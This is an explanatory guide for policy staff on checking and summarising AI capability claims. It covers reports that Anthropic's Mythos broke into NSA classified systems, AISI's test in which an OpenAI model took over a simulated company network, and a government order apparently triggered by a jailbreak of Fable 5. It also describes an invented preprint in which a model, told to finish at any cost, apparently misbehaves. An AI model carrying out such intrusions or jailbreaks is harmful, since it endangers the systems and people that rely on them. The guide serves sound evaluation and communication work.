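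The wrong date also made it look more likely that the break-in prompted the government's order against Anthropic. Tom's Hardware suggested that a break-in on June 11 explained the order the next day. TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours* made the same connection, although it also reported that the official trigger was the jailbreak of Fable 5. Nobody has produced evidence that officials had the NSA test in mind, though they may well have. TechSpot noted that no agency had confirmed Warner's claim, then wrote that, if true, it meant Mythos had compromised the systems "autonomously". Warner, as quoted, did not say how much people helped. Tom's Hardware cites a Financial Times report that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, so the model may have had expert help.

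Other writers attributed Warner's words to Rudd, who has not repeated them in public. When a Pakistani newspaper carried Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, AP reports* (2026), the line under the headline began "NSA chief says". International Business Times UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* set out to correct the story and noted that the NSA had made no official statement, but it also attributed the quotation to Rudd.

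The same outlet's earlier and more dramatic article, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*, said Rudd told Warner that Mythos got into nearly every system "it was tested against". This is probably what Rudd meant, and it is a much smaller claim than saying Mythos got into almost all of the government's classified systems. But Warner's quoted sentence did not include that limit, so the writer had added it without saying so.

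### The official's account

On June 23, twelve days after the hearing, an unnamed US official disputed part of the story. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported for the Associated Press (AP) that Anthropic had run the test with US intelligence agencies through Project Glasswing. The official said Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, which did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Epoch AI had also distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them, but Anthropic's demonstration for Garbarino had blurred the distinction.

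| | Warner, June 11 | Unnamed official, June 23 | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Mythos did | "Broke into" systems | Identified "certain vulnerabilities" | Whether it exploited any of them, and how long that took |
| How many systems | "Almost all of our classified systems" | No number | How many the agencies tested, and who chose them |
| Conditions | None given | A joint test through Project Glasswing | The version of Mythos, its starting access and the help it had |
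| Comparison | "Not in weeks" | None given | How long a human team would take on the same systems |

The official did not say that Mythos had failed to break in. Mythos could have found a flaw within hours and exploited it the next day, or never. It is also unclear whom to believe. Warner is a named senator with access to secret intelligence who was reporting what a named general said, and misstating it in public would be embarrassing. The official may have known the test better, but could also have wanted to play down a weakness in the government's own networks. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, pointed out that the AP account relied on one unnamed official.

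A dozen articles therefore trace back to two sources, and neither has published any evidence. The "debunking" headlines could also mislead an aide, because they refuted an outside attack, which Warner had not alleged. Some of the testing was real. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, reported that the NSA's red teams, which attack the agency's own systems to find weaknesses, had been authorised to use Mythos through Glasswing.

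An aide who checked the claim on June 12 would have found no dispute, so it is worth searching again just before the member speaks. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, told Straight Arrow that corrections often fail to reach the people who believed the original. On June 29, six days after the AP story, IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), written for security professionals, included the official's caveat but misquoted Warner as saying "not just within weeks, but within hours".

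### What the secrecy hides

The number of systems tested would make a large difference. If the agencies tested ten systems chosen at random and Mythos got into nine, its success rate across all such systems could plausibly be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 percent. If they picked the ten oldest systems, they could infer little about the rest from the result.

The access Mythos started with matters as much. The government keeps its main classified networks apart from the public internet, so the testers probably had to place Mythos inside or give it the software to examine. A foreign attacker would first have to gain that access. But an employee who turned spy would already be inside, so it is sensible to start a test there.

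The comparison in "not in weeks but in hours" is the easiest part to overlook. It implies that people would need weeks, but sometimes they do not. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that a two-person team took one hour to get into a weapon system and one day to take full control of it. Testers had found critical weaknesses in nearly all the major weapon programmes they tested between 2012 and 2017. Weapons under development are not intelligence networks, but the report shows that, years before Mythos, human teams could get into some sensitive military systems within hours. The more important change may be that a model can do this cheaply and repeatedly, which neither Warner nor the official addressed.

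Warner used milder language on July 21 when introducing a bill to require secure testing of the most advanced models. According to his prepared remarks, which his office published as *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (2026), frontier models can "help identify cyber vulnerabilities" and automate sophisticated cyber operations. The speech does not mention the NSA test. He may have accepted the official's correction, wanted to avoid discussing secret material, or been making a broader case. An aide could ask Warner's staff whether he stands by "broke into".

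Staff of the Intelligence Committees who hold security clearances could ask the NSA for the missing facts. They might not be able to share the answers but may be able to say whether Warner's public description was fair. Until then, the member could safely say, "Senator Warner says the NSA's director told him that an AI model broke into almost all of our classified systems within hours. An unnamed official has since said that it found certain vulnerabilities in that time, which doesn't mean it could exploit them." If the speech has no room for both sentences, the member should probably use a different example.

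### Who can give a second opinion

The best person to ask about Warner's claim would be someone who has broken into government networks with permission and who neither works for a Glasswing partner nor signed the letter against the June order. Staff can send that person the exact sentence and ask what else they would need to know before finding it surprising. Most AI experts have some interest at stake, so the practical test is whether the person would lose money, funding or an argument if the claim were wrong.

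The Congressional Research Service (CRS) is usually the quickest official source. It works only for Congress and keeps requests confidential. An analyst can often talk to an aide within a day or so, while a written memo may take days or weeks. Analysts read and explain research but do not test AI models. Wilson reports that the acting head of the Library of Congress, which includes CRS, told a hearing in March that the service could not risk a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson thinks this caution holds back the service's use of AI, but it is useful when checking a claim. In Britain, parliamentary staff can turn to the Commons and Lords libraries or to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, which has outside experts review its short briefings.

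GAO's work is deeper but slower. Its scientists and engineers write technology assessments, and it can demand documents from agencies, but a full report often takes a year or more. It gives priority to work required by law and to requests from committee leaders, so a junior member's office may do better to call its specialists or look for an existing report. The Office of Technology Assessment did similar work for Congress and produced about 750 reports before it closed in 1995. Its major studies commonly took more than a year, so it could not have checked Warner's remark in an afternoon either.

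Government testing institutes have direct experience of the models. The US institute is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which an office can reach through the department's legislative staff. A conversation might take a few days to arrange, but a new test would take much longer. The centre also belongs to an administration that was in dispute with Anthropic. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes many of its results, so an aide can often look up an answer, but its access to models depends partly on other governments. According to Straight Arrow, the June order cut it off from Mythos.

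Independent evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI may answer a short email within days, but their published investigations take weeks. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came out about six weeks after Hugging Face announced the attack, and Epoch's review of Mythos came out about two months after Anthropic announced the model. Some evaluators depend on developers for access or income, so an aide should ask about both.

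The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which launched on November 19, 2026, could become a faster route. Its co-chairs are Reps. George Whitesides (D-California), Don Beyer (D-Virginia) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas). Smalley reports that the caucus plans to bring in developers, independent experts and government officials to brief lawmakers, and to help members who do not sit on the relevant committees. It could be especially useful if it kept a list of experts willing to answer a question within a day and noted who funds each one. But the caucus also wants to pass legislation, and its own claims need tracing too. In its one-page summary, it asserts that AI tools have "drastically reduced" the skills needed for cyberattacks. An aide could ask the co-chairs' offices how large the reduction was, for whom, and compared with which earlier tools.

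Wilson requested $1 million for the proposed Congressional Capacity and Technology Office (C-TECH), a training office. It would start with six staff, who would hold training sessions and office hours and help House offices use approved AI tools. Its job would not include checking research findings, but it could teach House staff to upload the original paper to a chatbot, ask for the number tested, the conditions and the comparison, and then check the answers against the paper.

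## Writing a one-page summary of a result nobody has reviewed

Tracing a claim can take an afternoon, partly because researchers often leave it to others to summarize their work. In a post on presenting its findings, METR (2025) argues that if researchers do not write the summary, people who know less about the work probably will, and may take less care. METR tries to describe its work as accurately as it can at every length, from one sentence to the full paper. An aide who turns a researcher's page into a memo needs the same accuracy in less space.

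### What offices read

Most research on how to present evidence to policymakers comes from health policy. *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers* covers a format called "graded entry", in which the reader gets one page, then a longer report, then the complete research. A researcher with an AI result can copy this by putting the paper's page number beside each figure.

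The covering email can be very short. In the randomised trial described in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, researchers emailed state legislative offices up to 75 times over 13 months. They usually introduced themselves, explained why the subject was timely, gave a link and offered to answer questions.

Staff and legislators want slightly different things. Brownson and colleagues found this with their briefs on cancer screening, and the review *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* also reports different preferences. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, a trial of emails to state legislators, used "child maltreatment" in the subject line on the assumption that more legislators would know it than the technical term, "adverse childhood experiences". Similarly, "simulated company network" is better than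 the specialists' term, "cyber range". The trial's effects differed by party, so it is worth showing a draft page to an aide from each.

### The finding, its status and the number

The first sentence should give the result. The second should give its status: who did the work, when they published it and who outside the team has checked it. "Preliminary" is a poor description because it could mean anything from a rough draft to a finished paper awaiting review.

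Researchers often worry that readers will trust them less if they admit doubt. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In the first experiment, some people read a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed in the UK. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the numbers averaged 4.5 for the single figure, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague sentence. The range did not change trust in the people who wrote the report.

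Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, which used COVID-19 figures and surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries. Giving a range slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source, while a vague warning about uncertainty reduced trust in both.

The way a summary states uncertainty can affect how much readers trust it. In one of the 2020 experiments, a central figure followed by a range did not reduce trust, but a range on its own did, and so did a figure with "±". Readers did not notice the word "estimated", and halving or doubling the width of the range barely changed how uncertain they thought the figure was. A researcher whose range includes zero should therefore add that there may be no effect.

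These experiments tested members of the public, mostly with familiar statistics. They examined doubt about a number, and van der Bles and colleagues left doubt about the quality of the underlying research for later work. A status line such as "No outside expert has checked this" raises doubt about quality, so it might reduce trust somewhat. The researcher should include it anyway, because an aide who learns later from an opponent that the work is unreviewed will trust the researcher much less. Some readers will also react badly to an honest range. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 8 and 20 percent of people in earlier studies took ranges as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence.

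The summary should lead with the typical result and the number of attempts. When there are few attempts, "12 of 12" is better than "100 percent" because a model that succeeds 12 times out of 12 could still have a true failure rate of about one in five.

### When the caveat is the finding

García Martínez argues for leaving out detail because a member has to be able to repeat the message. Researchers object that the detail an advocate cuts is often the finding itself. In the invented preprint about the office log, for example, that detail is the order to finish at any cost.

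In 2025, METR found that experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, though they had expected to be faster. METR considered leading with the developers' overestimate of the tools' benefit, which had stronger evidence and seemed more likely to hold elsewhere, but decided that this would underplay an effect it had measured. It led with the slowdown, and put the developers' experience, the size of their projects and the number of people and tasks in the title and subtitle of the main chart.

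METR learned to do this from an earlier paper. That paper measured how long a task AI could complete, and many readers thought it covered all tasks, when it covered only software tasks that a computer can score. The paper discussed this limit at length, but METR wished it had explained it more clearly in places such as the blog post.

Researchers and aides can decide which conditions belong in the main sentence by deleting them one at a time. A condition has to stay if a listener would believe something false without it, but it can move further down the page if removing it only makes the sentence less precise. The resulting sentence can still be short enough to say aloud: "With its safeguards off and nobody defending, an OpenAI model broke into a well-protected test network 12 times out of 12." The writer can read it to a colleague and, the next day, ask them to repeat it. If the colleague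 has forgotten "safeguards off", the sentence needs rewording.

### The contrary result, the funding and the request

The contrary result on the page should be the strongest one the researcher knows of, preferably about the same model or claim, because a weak one only makes the page look balanced. Funding should appear next to the status line, since the reader uses both to decide how much to trust the work. That line should also include who gave the team access to the model.

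The policy request should go on a separate page, so that an office can use the finding without accepting the request. The UK's AISI published the test results behind the sentence above on December 1, 2026. By the next day, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, had published its advice separately in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

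### One result written twice

The fair one-page summary below relies mainly on AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) and on Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which gives a fuller list of conditions taken from the technical report. The contrary result comes from another evaluator, Irregular, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

> **OpenAI model breaks into a well-protected test network**
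>
> With its safeguards off and nobody defending, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the research systems of a simulated company in 12 of 12 runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168. AISI, part of the UK government, ran the test and published its own report on December 1, 2026, which no journal has reviewed. OpenAI provided the model before release. The network had strong security and no planted way in, but it was small, with no cloud services or real users, and a setup error gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. In a contrary result, Irregular tested a closely related model, GPT-6 Astra, on real software and hardware. It solved 39 percent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones. It is not known how GPT-6.2 Astra would do against an active security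 team, or with a skilled attacker guiding it.

The misleading page is invented, though most of its facts are accurate.

> **AI hacks hardened corporate network in five hours**
>
> An OpenAI model broke into a hardened corporate network in 5 hours and 18 minutes for just $50, using hacking tools it built without human help. British government experts spent five months building the defences, which did not stop the model once. The head of the UK's AI Security Institute admitted that the models "blew through" the test, and Britain's cyber agency is already reporting a marked rise in AI-driven attacks. No company is safe, and Congress must pass mandatory licensing for AI developers now.

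The second version gives the time and cost of the fastest run. Constantin (2026) also used that run in the headline, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, but gave the medians, which are about three times as high, further down.

The second version also leaves out that the company was simulated and that the safeguards were off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) uses the second of the two sentences in its abstract to warn that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on. A one-page summary has room for the same warning.

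The five months of building work sound impressive, but nobody was operating the defences. The sentence about rising attacks is true, but its position implies that criminals are already doing what the model did. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency said none of the weaknesses used in those attacks were new. "No company is safe" has no source, and the request for licensing comes straight after it, although the test had nothing to do with licences.

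Someone who wanted to reassure Congress could mislead just as easily by writing "OpenAI's model fails every one of the hardest hacking challenges", which is accurate for Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra. The fair page avoids both slants partly because its last line leaves open whether the model would do better or worse under other conditions. A security team might have stopped it, but Zorz notes that a human guide or a bigger budget could have made it more effective.

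The second version is livelier, and a busy aide might well prefer it. An aide with only half a page can keep the fair version's first paragraph, status line and contrary result, and link to the rest. The memo can then add what the researcher could not, such as which bill the result affects and how confident the office is in it.

### Correcting the page

Summaries of AI results go out of date quickly. A member who in December cited Mythos Preview's April result on an easier AISI network as the best AI could do would be far behind. The page should therefore have a date, and the researcher should keep a list of everyone who received it.

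In February 2026, METR (2026) revised its slowdown result after a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The original developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, but the true figure could have been from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took an estimated 4 percent less time, with a range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of the developers had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. It called the new data only very weak evidence of the size of the improvement and published both sets of data.

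People repeated even this careful correction without its conditions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complained about posts claiming that the new research showed an 18 percent productivity boost. A correction, like the original, therefore needs its main condition in the first sentence. METR's could have begun, "AI probably speeds up these developers now, but our new data is too unreliable to say by how much."

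The correction should go to everyone who received the first page, with "correction" in the subject line. It should open with the old claim and the new one. If another team repeated the office log test and found a much lower rate, the researcher could write: "In March we told you 12 in 100. Another team has found 2 in 100, and we do not yet know why the results differ." The gap is larger than chance would usually produce, so averaging the two results would hide a difference that needs explaining. The researcher should also say whether any policy request based on the old number still stands.

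When a correction arrives, the aide can search the office's talking points, letters and draft speeches for the old figure, and warn the member if they have already used it in public.

### Education and lobbying

An American charity also has to decide whether the summary counts as lobbying. Tax law limits how much public charities may lobby, and Political Law Briefing (2026) notes that the cost of researching and preparing lobbying materials also counts toward that limit.

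Many charities choose to have their lobbying measured by what they spend. For these charities, the federal regulation *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications* (eCFR) treats a message to a legislator or an aide as direct lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity is not lobbying when it gives a state legislator a paper on the state's environmental problems that takes no position on any bill or proposal. Another example counts an employee's letter to members of Congress as lobbying because it supports the charity's position on a pending bill. A charity could therefore hand out the fair page above without counting it as lobbying. The call for licensing in the second version would probably make that page lobbying, particularly if a licensing bill were pending.

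One exception to the IRS lobbying rules lets a charity take a view on a bill in a nonpartisan analysis. The law firm Morgan Lewis explains that the analysis must contain a "sufficiently full and fair exposition" of the facts for readers to reach their own conclusion. The charity must not send it only to people on one side or directly urge readers to act on the bill. Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* recommends this exception to charities that want to advocate more while spending less on lobbying.

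Another exception covers technical advice given in reply to a written request from a legislative body or committee. A request from one senator's aide is not enough, so if an aide wants a charity's opinion on a clause, it is safer for the committee to ask in writing.

A page that takes a view on a bill can count as lobbying because of how it is used later. Suppose a charity sends such a report to 50 people, then two months later sends it to 10,000 with a letter urging them to write to their senators. The report's costs from the six months before the second mailing count as lobbying of the public, unless the charity can show that it prepared the report mainly for another purpose. The charity can avoid this by distributing the report widely before any such campaign.

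These tax rules do not apply to companies and trade associations, which report their lobbying under the disclosure law instead. The basic test also does not measure balance, so if the charity in the example cut the last sentence from the misleading page, it could probably count the rest as education.

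## Judging whether a briefing changed anything

Groups that brief legislators usually count their results in meetings held, statements signed or bills supported. They cite these figures when asking aides for another meeting or donors for another grant. It is hard to tell how much the briefings contributed, because a member who backs a bill after a briefing might have backed it anyway. In other policy areas, researchers have dealt with this problem by randomly choosing which politicians receive information.

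### Experiments with legislators and mayors

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes an experiment in a US state legislature, where Zelizer worked as an intern for the veterans' caucus, a group of members interested in veterans' affairs. Zelizer met 76 legislators one at a time and briefed each on four veterans' bills drawn at random from 16, explaining the problem each bill addressed, the current law, the proposed change and the cost. For each legislator, the other 12 bills were the comparison.

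Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they heard about and 8.1 percent of the others. That is more than a 60 percent increase, but only about 16 extra cosponsorships from 76 meetings, or one for every five meetings. The effect was mostly among legislators who already tended to support the same bills as the sponsor, which fits Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists mainly help their allies.

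One bill had a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings covered it critically. About 93 percent of the legislators who did not hear about the error voted for the bill, compared with 76 percent of those who did. Zelizer finds this reassuring but warns that a single bill, chosen after the fact, is weak evidence. The sponsor had also corrected the error before the vote, so some of the briefed legislators may have been acting on an outdated warning.

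Briefings also affected legislators who did not attend them. When Zelizer repeated the experiment a year later, the effect on legislators who shared an office with a briefed colleague was nearly 80 percent as large as the effect of attending a briefing. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow* (2019), Zelizer concludes that changing one legislator's mind can lead others to follow.

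*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a convention. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session summarising several randomised trials in which letters reminding people to pay their taxes had worked. After 15 to 24 months, 32 percent of the municipalities in the comparison group were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors attended, so the invitations raised the probability by about 4 points on average. A funder who pays for invitations should expect an effect nearer 4 points than 10.

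Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the mayors may simply have learned that the letters existed, or that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. They also ran an experiment on early childhood programmes with 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors. The officials gave more weight to larger studies, though less than statistical theory recommends, and about a quarter did not change their estimates after seeing a result.

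Information about voters' opinions can also affect how legislators vote. For *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans in 2008 about the governor's spending proposals and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents' opinions.

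*Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes, 2019) is closer to an aide's own situation, but it is weaker evidence of cause and effect. It surveyed about a hundred senior aides and compared their guesses about constituents' opinions with polling estimates. The aides often guessed badly, and those who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more distorted views of those opinions. The groups may have misled them, or the aides may have chosen groups that already agreed with them.

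In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025) analysed citations in congressional committee documents and think tank reports. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled committees, and the two parties' committees seldom cited the same papers. Citations show the research that staff used in an argument, which may not be the research that persuaded them.

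### How far this carries over to AI

The legislators in Zelizer's study heard about veterans' bills from a bipartisan caucus that had not endorsed any of the bills. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, so nobody gave a counter-briefing. An office that hears about AI risk from a developer may hear the opposite from a trade association the same week. An AI briefing could therefore have a smaller effect than the briefings Zelizer studied, or its effect could wear off sooner. The effect could also be larger for members who have not thought about the subject and hear only one side.

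The Brazilian result depended on good evidence and a policy that was easy to adopt. Several trials had tested the letters, which cost little and which a mayor could send without anyone's vote. Few findings about AI behaviour have been tested that much, and one member of Congress cannot enact anything alone. Hjort and colleagues also worked with a municipal association that the mayors trusted, and they note that think tanks or journalists might get a different response.

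The staff survey applies more directly, because AI groups bring polls to nearly every meeting. An aide who hears mainly from one side may misjudge both what voters want from AI rules and how dangerous AI is. The partisan gap in citations is a poorer guide, because concern about AI crosses party lines more than concern about issues like climate change, and some of the loudest warnings come from Republicans.

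### Four different outcomes

Attention, stated belief, sponsorship and enacted text are different outcomes of a briefing, though evaluators often treat them as the same. Each is harder to achieve than the one before, and an early one often doesn't lead to the next.

| Outcome | What counts | Example from 2026 | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Meetings, letters, hearing questions | Dozens of members called for action within days of Coxon's resignation | Whether they believed the warning |
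| Stated belief | What a member says publicly about the risk or the remedy | Trahan said Mythos had demonstrated "enormous risk" | Whether the member will act on it |
| Sponsorship | A name on a bill or amendment | Six members put their names to the FRONTIER Act | Whether the bill will move |
| Enacted text | A clause in a law | None from the main federal proposals by December 4 | Who was responsible for the clause |

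A signature on a campaign statement, which is what ControlAI's sign-up rates measure, is a stated belief.

Attention can fade quickly after a briefing. Schumer held three AI briefings for all senators and nine forums during the 2023–2024 Congress. According to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, Congress then paid little attention to AI until the news about Mythos. The earlier briefings may have prepared some senators to take Mythos seriously, but Schumer invited every senator, so there is no uninvited group to compare them with.

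*What Washington Says About AGI* (zroe1, 2026), a January post on the discussion site LessWrong, is the broadest count so far of what members of Congress say they believe about AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. zroe1 spent a few hundred dollars having Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for every member's statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored the members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on competition with China. Few members took AGI seriously, and those who did were not concentrated in either party. The parties differed on existential risk only among members with the most extreme scores.

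The writer warns that the exercise is subjective and noisy. Claude found no substantial quotations from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, which could be due to indifference, caution or a failed search. The results would be more convincing if two people had scored a random sample by hand and compared their scores with the model's.

The post is still valuable because it came out about three months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so someone could repeat the exercise on statements made since then and see which members changed. They would need to run the same two models on both periods, because a newer model might find more quotations and make Congress look more worried than before.

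### What Mythos changed for Lori Trahan

Trahan has given the most specific account of an AI disclosure affecting a member's work. In her May 2026 CommonWealth Beacon article, *Congress must act now on AI*, she described the Mythos model and the lack of any federal law on frontier AI. "After Mythos, I went to work trying to change that," she wrote, adding that she had begun negotiating with Representative Jay Obernolte. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) reports that Obernolte had been trying for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state laws. In June the two published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes as a way to get feedback before introducing a bill.

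The order of events supports Trahan's account, but her views seem to have changed less than her willingness to negotiate. In May 2025, Trahan (2025) attacked a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but she agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for businesses and consumers, and she wanted independent audits of technology companies. A year later, in Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, she said she would override state laws only in exchange for the strongest possible federal standard. That is roughly what her 2025 position implied. She also had a reason to stress Mythos, because it helped explain a compromise that many Democrats disliked.

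Much of the draft's text came from elsewhere. Bullock found that some of its transparency rules matched those of California's SB 53 almost word for word, and SB 53 became law before Mythos existed. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, thinks it was probably no coincidence that the draft appeared soon after the Illinois legislature passed a bill requiring outside audits. The draft also came out the same week as Trump's executive order on AI.

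Other Democrats had heard the same news about Mythos and reacted differently. A group of House Democrats refused to support the draft in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026), issued the day the draft came out. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that progressives in Trahan's own state objected too. Many of the critics worried about AI as much as she did and objected to overriding state laws.

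Trahan credits a public announcement rather than a private briefing, so her case is weak evidence that private briefings work. It is better evidence that a public disclosure can speed up a negotiation between people who were already interested.

### From sponsors to laws

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports five original cosponsors besides Obernolte. The same six members had backed the June draft. The list had not grown in the seven weeks between the two, even though the government had ordered Anthropic to restrict its models and OpenAI had revealed the attack on Hugging Face in that time. Sponsors sometimes keep the first list short, so the names added later would be a better measure of support.

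Trahan soon used the incidents to promote the FRONTIER Act. On July 30, after Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, she called for hearings and urged Congress to advance the bill, according to WestfordCAT's *Trahan urges Congress to approve the FRONTIER Act after AI security breaches* (2026). The incidents cannot explain why she wrote the bill, but they may affect whether it passes.

Committee approval is easy to mistake for a law. In June the House Science Committee approved several bills that included parts of the discussion draft. InsideLowell's *House Panel Approves Key Trahan AI Priorities* quotes Trahan welcoming the "passage of these bills", though only the committee had passed them. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the House floor by September 17.

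In the Senate, too, attention to AI had not produced an agreed bill. While the September safety talks still had momentum, Gold and Wu wrote that the sudden agreement among AI chief executives hid a lack of consensus in Congress. On October 9, with the talks stalled, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that a deal on the bill still seemed a long way off.

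*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals in Congress as of December 4. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and a Republican, would also let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft would have blocked some state laws for three years.

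That is a large change in six months, and several groups could claim credit. Labour unions and consumer groups had attacked the override in June, safety groups had asked the Senate to preserve state laws in September, and Democrats had campaigned on AI in the autumn. A group that wants credit should be able to show drafts from before and after its meeting and point to the words that changed. Even then, another group may have asked for the same words. Access to lawmakers is poor evidence of influence on a bill's text, as Anthropic found when critics forced it to promise revisions to its own draft bill.

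Some of the clearest effects of the Mythos announcement were outside Congress, so a group that tracks only bills would miss them. According to Bullock, the White House had dismissed such risks for months before it set up voluntary testing of new models.

### Other causes to rule out

Someone evaluating an AI briefing in 2026 has to consider several other explanations for whatever happened next. Incidents are the most obvious, since the summer's attacks reached offices that no group had briefed. Polls also put pressure on members. Hendrix cites a survey in which 65 percent of Americans said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 53 percent of Republicans. The New Mexico experiment suggests that legislators respond to polling when it is about their own district.

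Elections affect the timing of proposals as well as members' positions. Hashim and Irwin noticed a burst of Democratic proposals in the weeks before the midterms, as the party prepared to take control of Congress. The influence of campaign money is harder to assess. Super PAC networks on both sides spent heavily while companies and advocacy groups were holding briefings, so a member who signs on to a bill after a briefing may have been thinking about a primary opponent's donors.

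Some movement also began before the events that people credit for it. On March 27, before Anthropic announced Mythos, Cantwell said she was committed to developing a federal standard, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026). An evaluator should record each member's position before the briefings start, or they could easily mistake an old position for a new one.

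### A test that a funder could pay for

The simplest way to account for all these causes is a waiting list. A group that wants to brief 120 offices could pair them by party, chamber, committee and past statements on AI, then toss a coin to decide which office in each pair gets a briefing now and which waits six months. Both groups of offices see the same incidents, polls and elections in the meantime, so these should affect them about equally.

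If 12 of the 60 briefed offices cosponsor a bill, the group would normally report 12 successes. But if 9 of the 60 waiting offices cosponsor it too, the briefings probably account for only about three. With so few offices, even that estimate is uncertain, and the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 19.

Congress is too small for a precise test of briefings on a single bill. Reliably detecting an effect the size of Zelizer's would take about 500 legislators with a briefing and 500 without, and Congress has only 535 voting members. Zelizer solved this problem by using 16 bills. A group could do the same with 16 AI measures, briefing each of its 120 offices on four of them. It could then compare 480 briefed office-bill pairs with 1,440 unbriefed ones. This design works best for briefings on specific bills, because a general warning about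 AI would probably affect an office's view of all 16. For general warnings, several groups could pool results from state legislatures.

Briefed aides may also tell colleagues in waiting offices what they learned, which would shrink the difference between the halves and make the briefing look less effective than it was. Evaluators can reduce sharing between the halves by putting offices that work closely together, such as those of members from the same state or subcommittee, in the same half.

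Briefers who cannot make a committee chair wait six months while a bill is moving can brief the few offices that matter most straight away, leave them out of the test and randomise the rest. The results would then apply to ordinary members, who may respond differently from chairs. Zelizer left out party leaders because they knew about the study, and still had 75 percent of the chamber.

The funder should agree on which outcomes to measure before the first meeting and promise to publish the results whatever they are. It should also avoid paying for each signature, because a group paid that way will first visit the offices that already support it.

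### Keeping a record of the room

This kind of test can show that a briefing worked without showing that it was accurate. To make accuracy checkable, the briefer needs to keep a same-day record of each factual claim, its source, its conditions, the contrary evidence offered and the request. The record can leave out what the aides said, so the office has little reason to object, and the briefer can send the office a copy.

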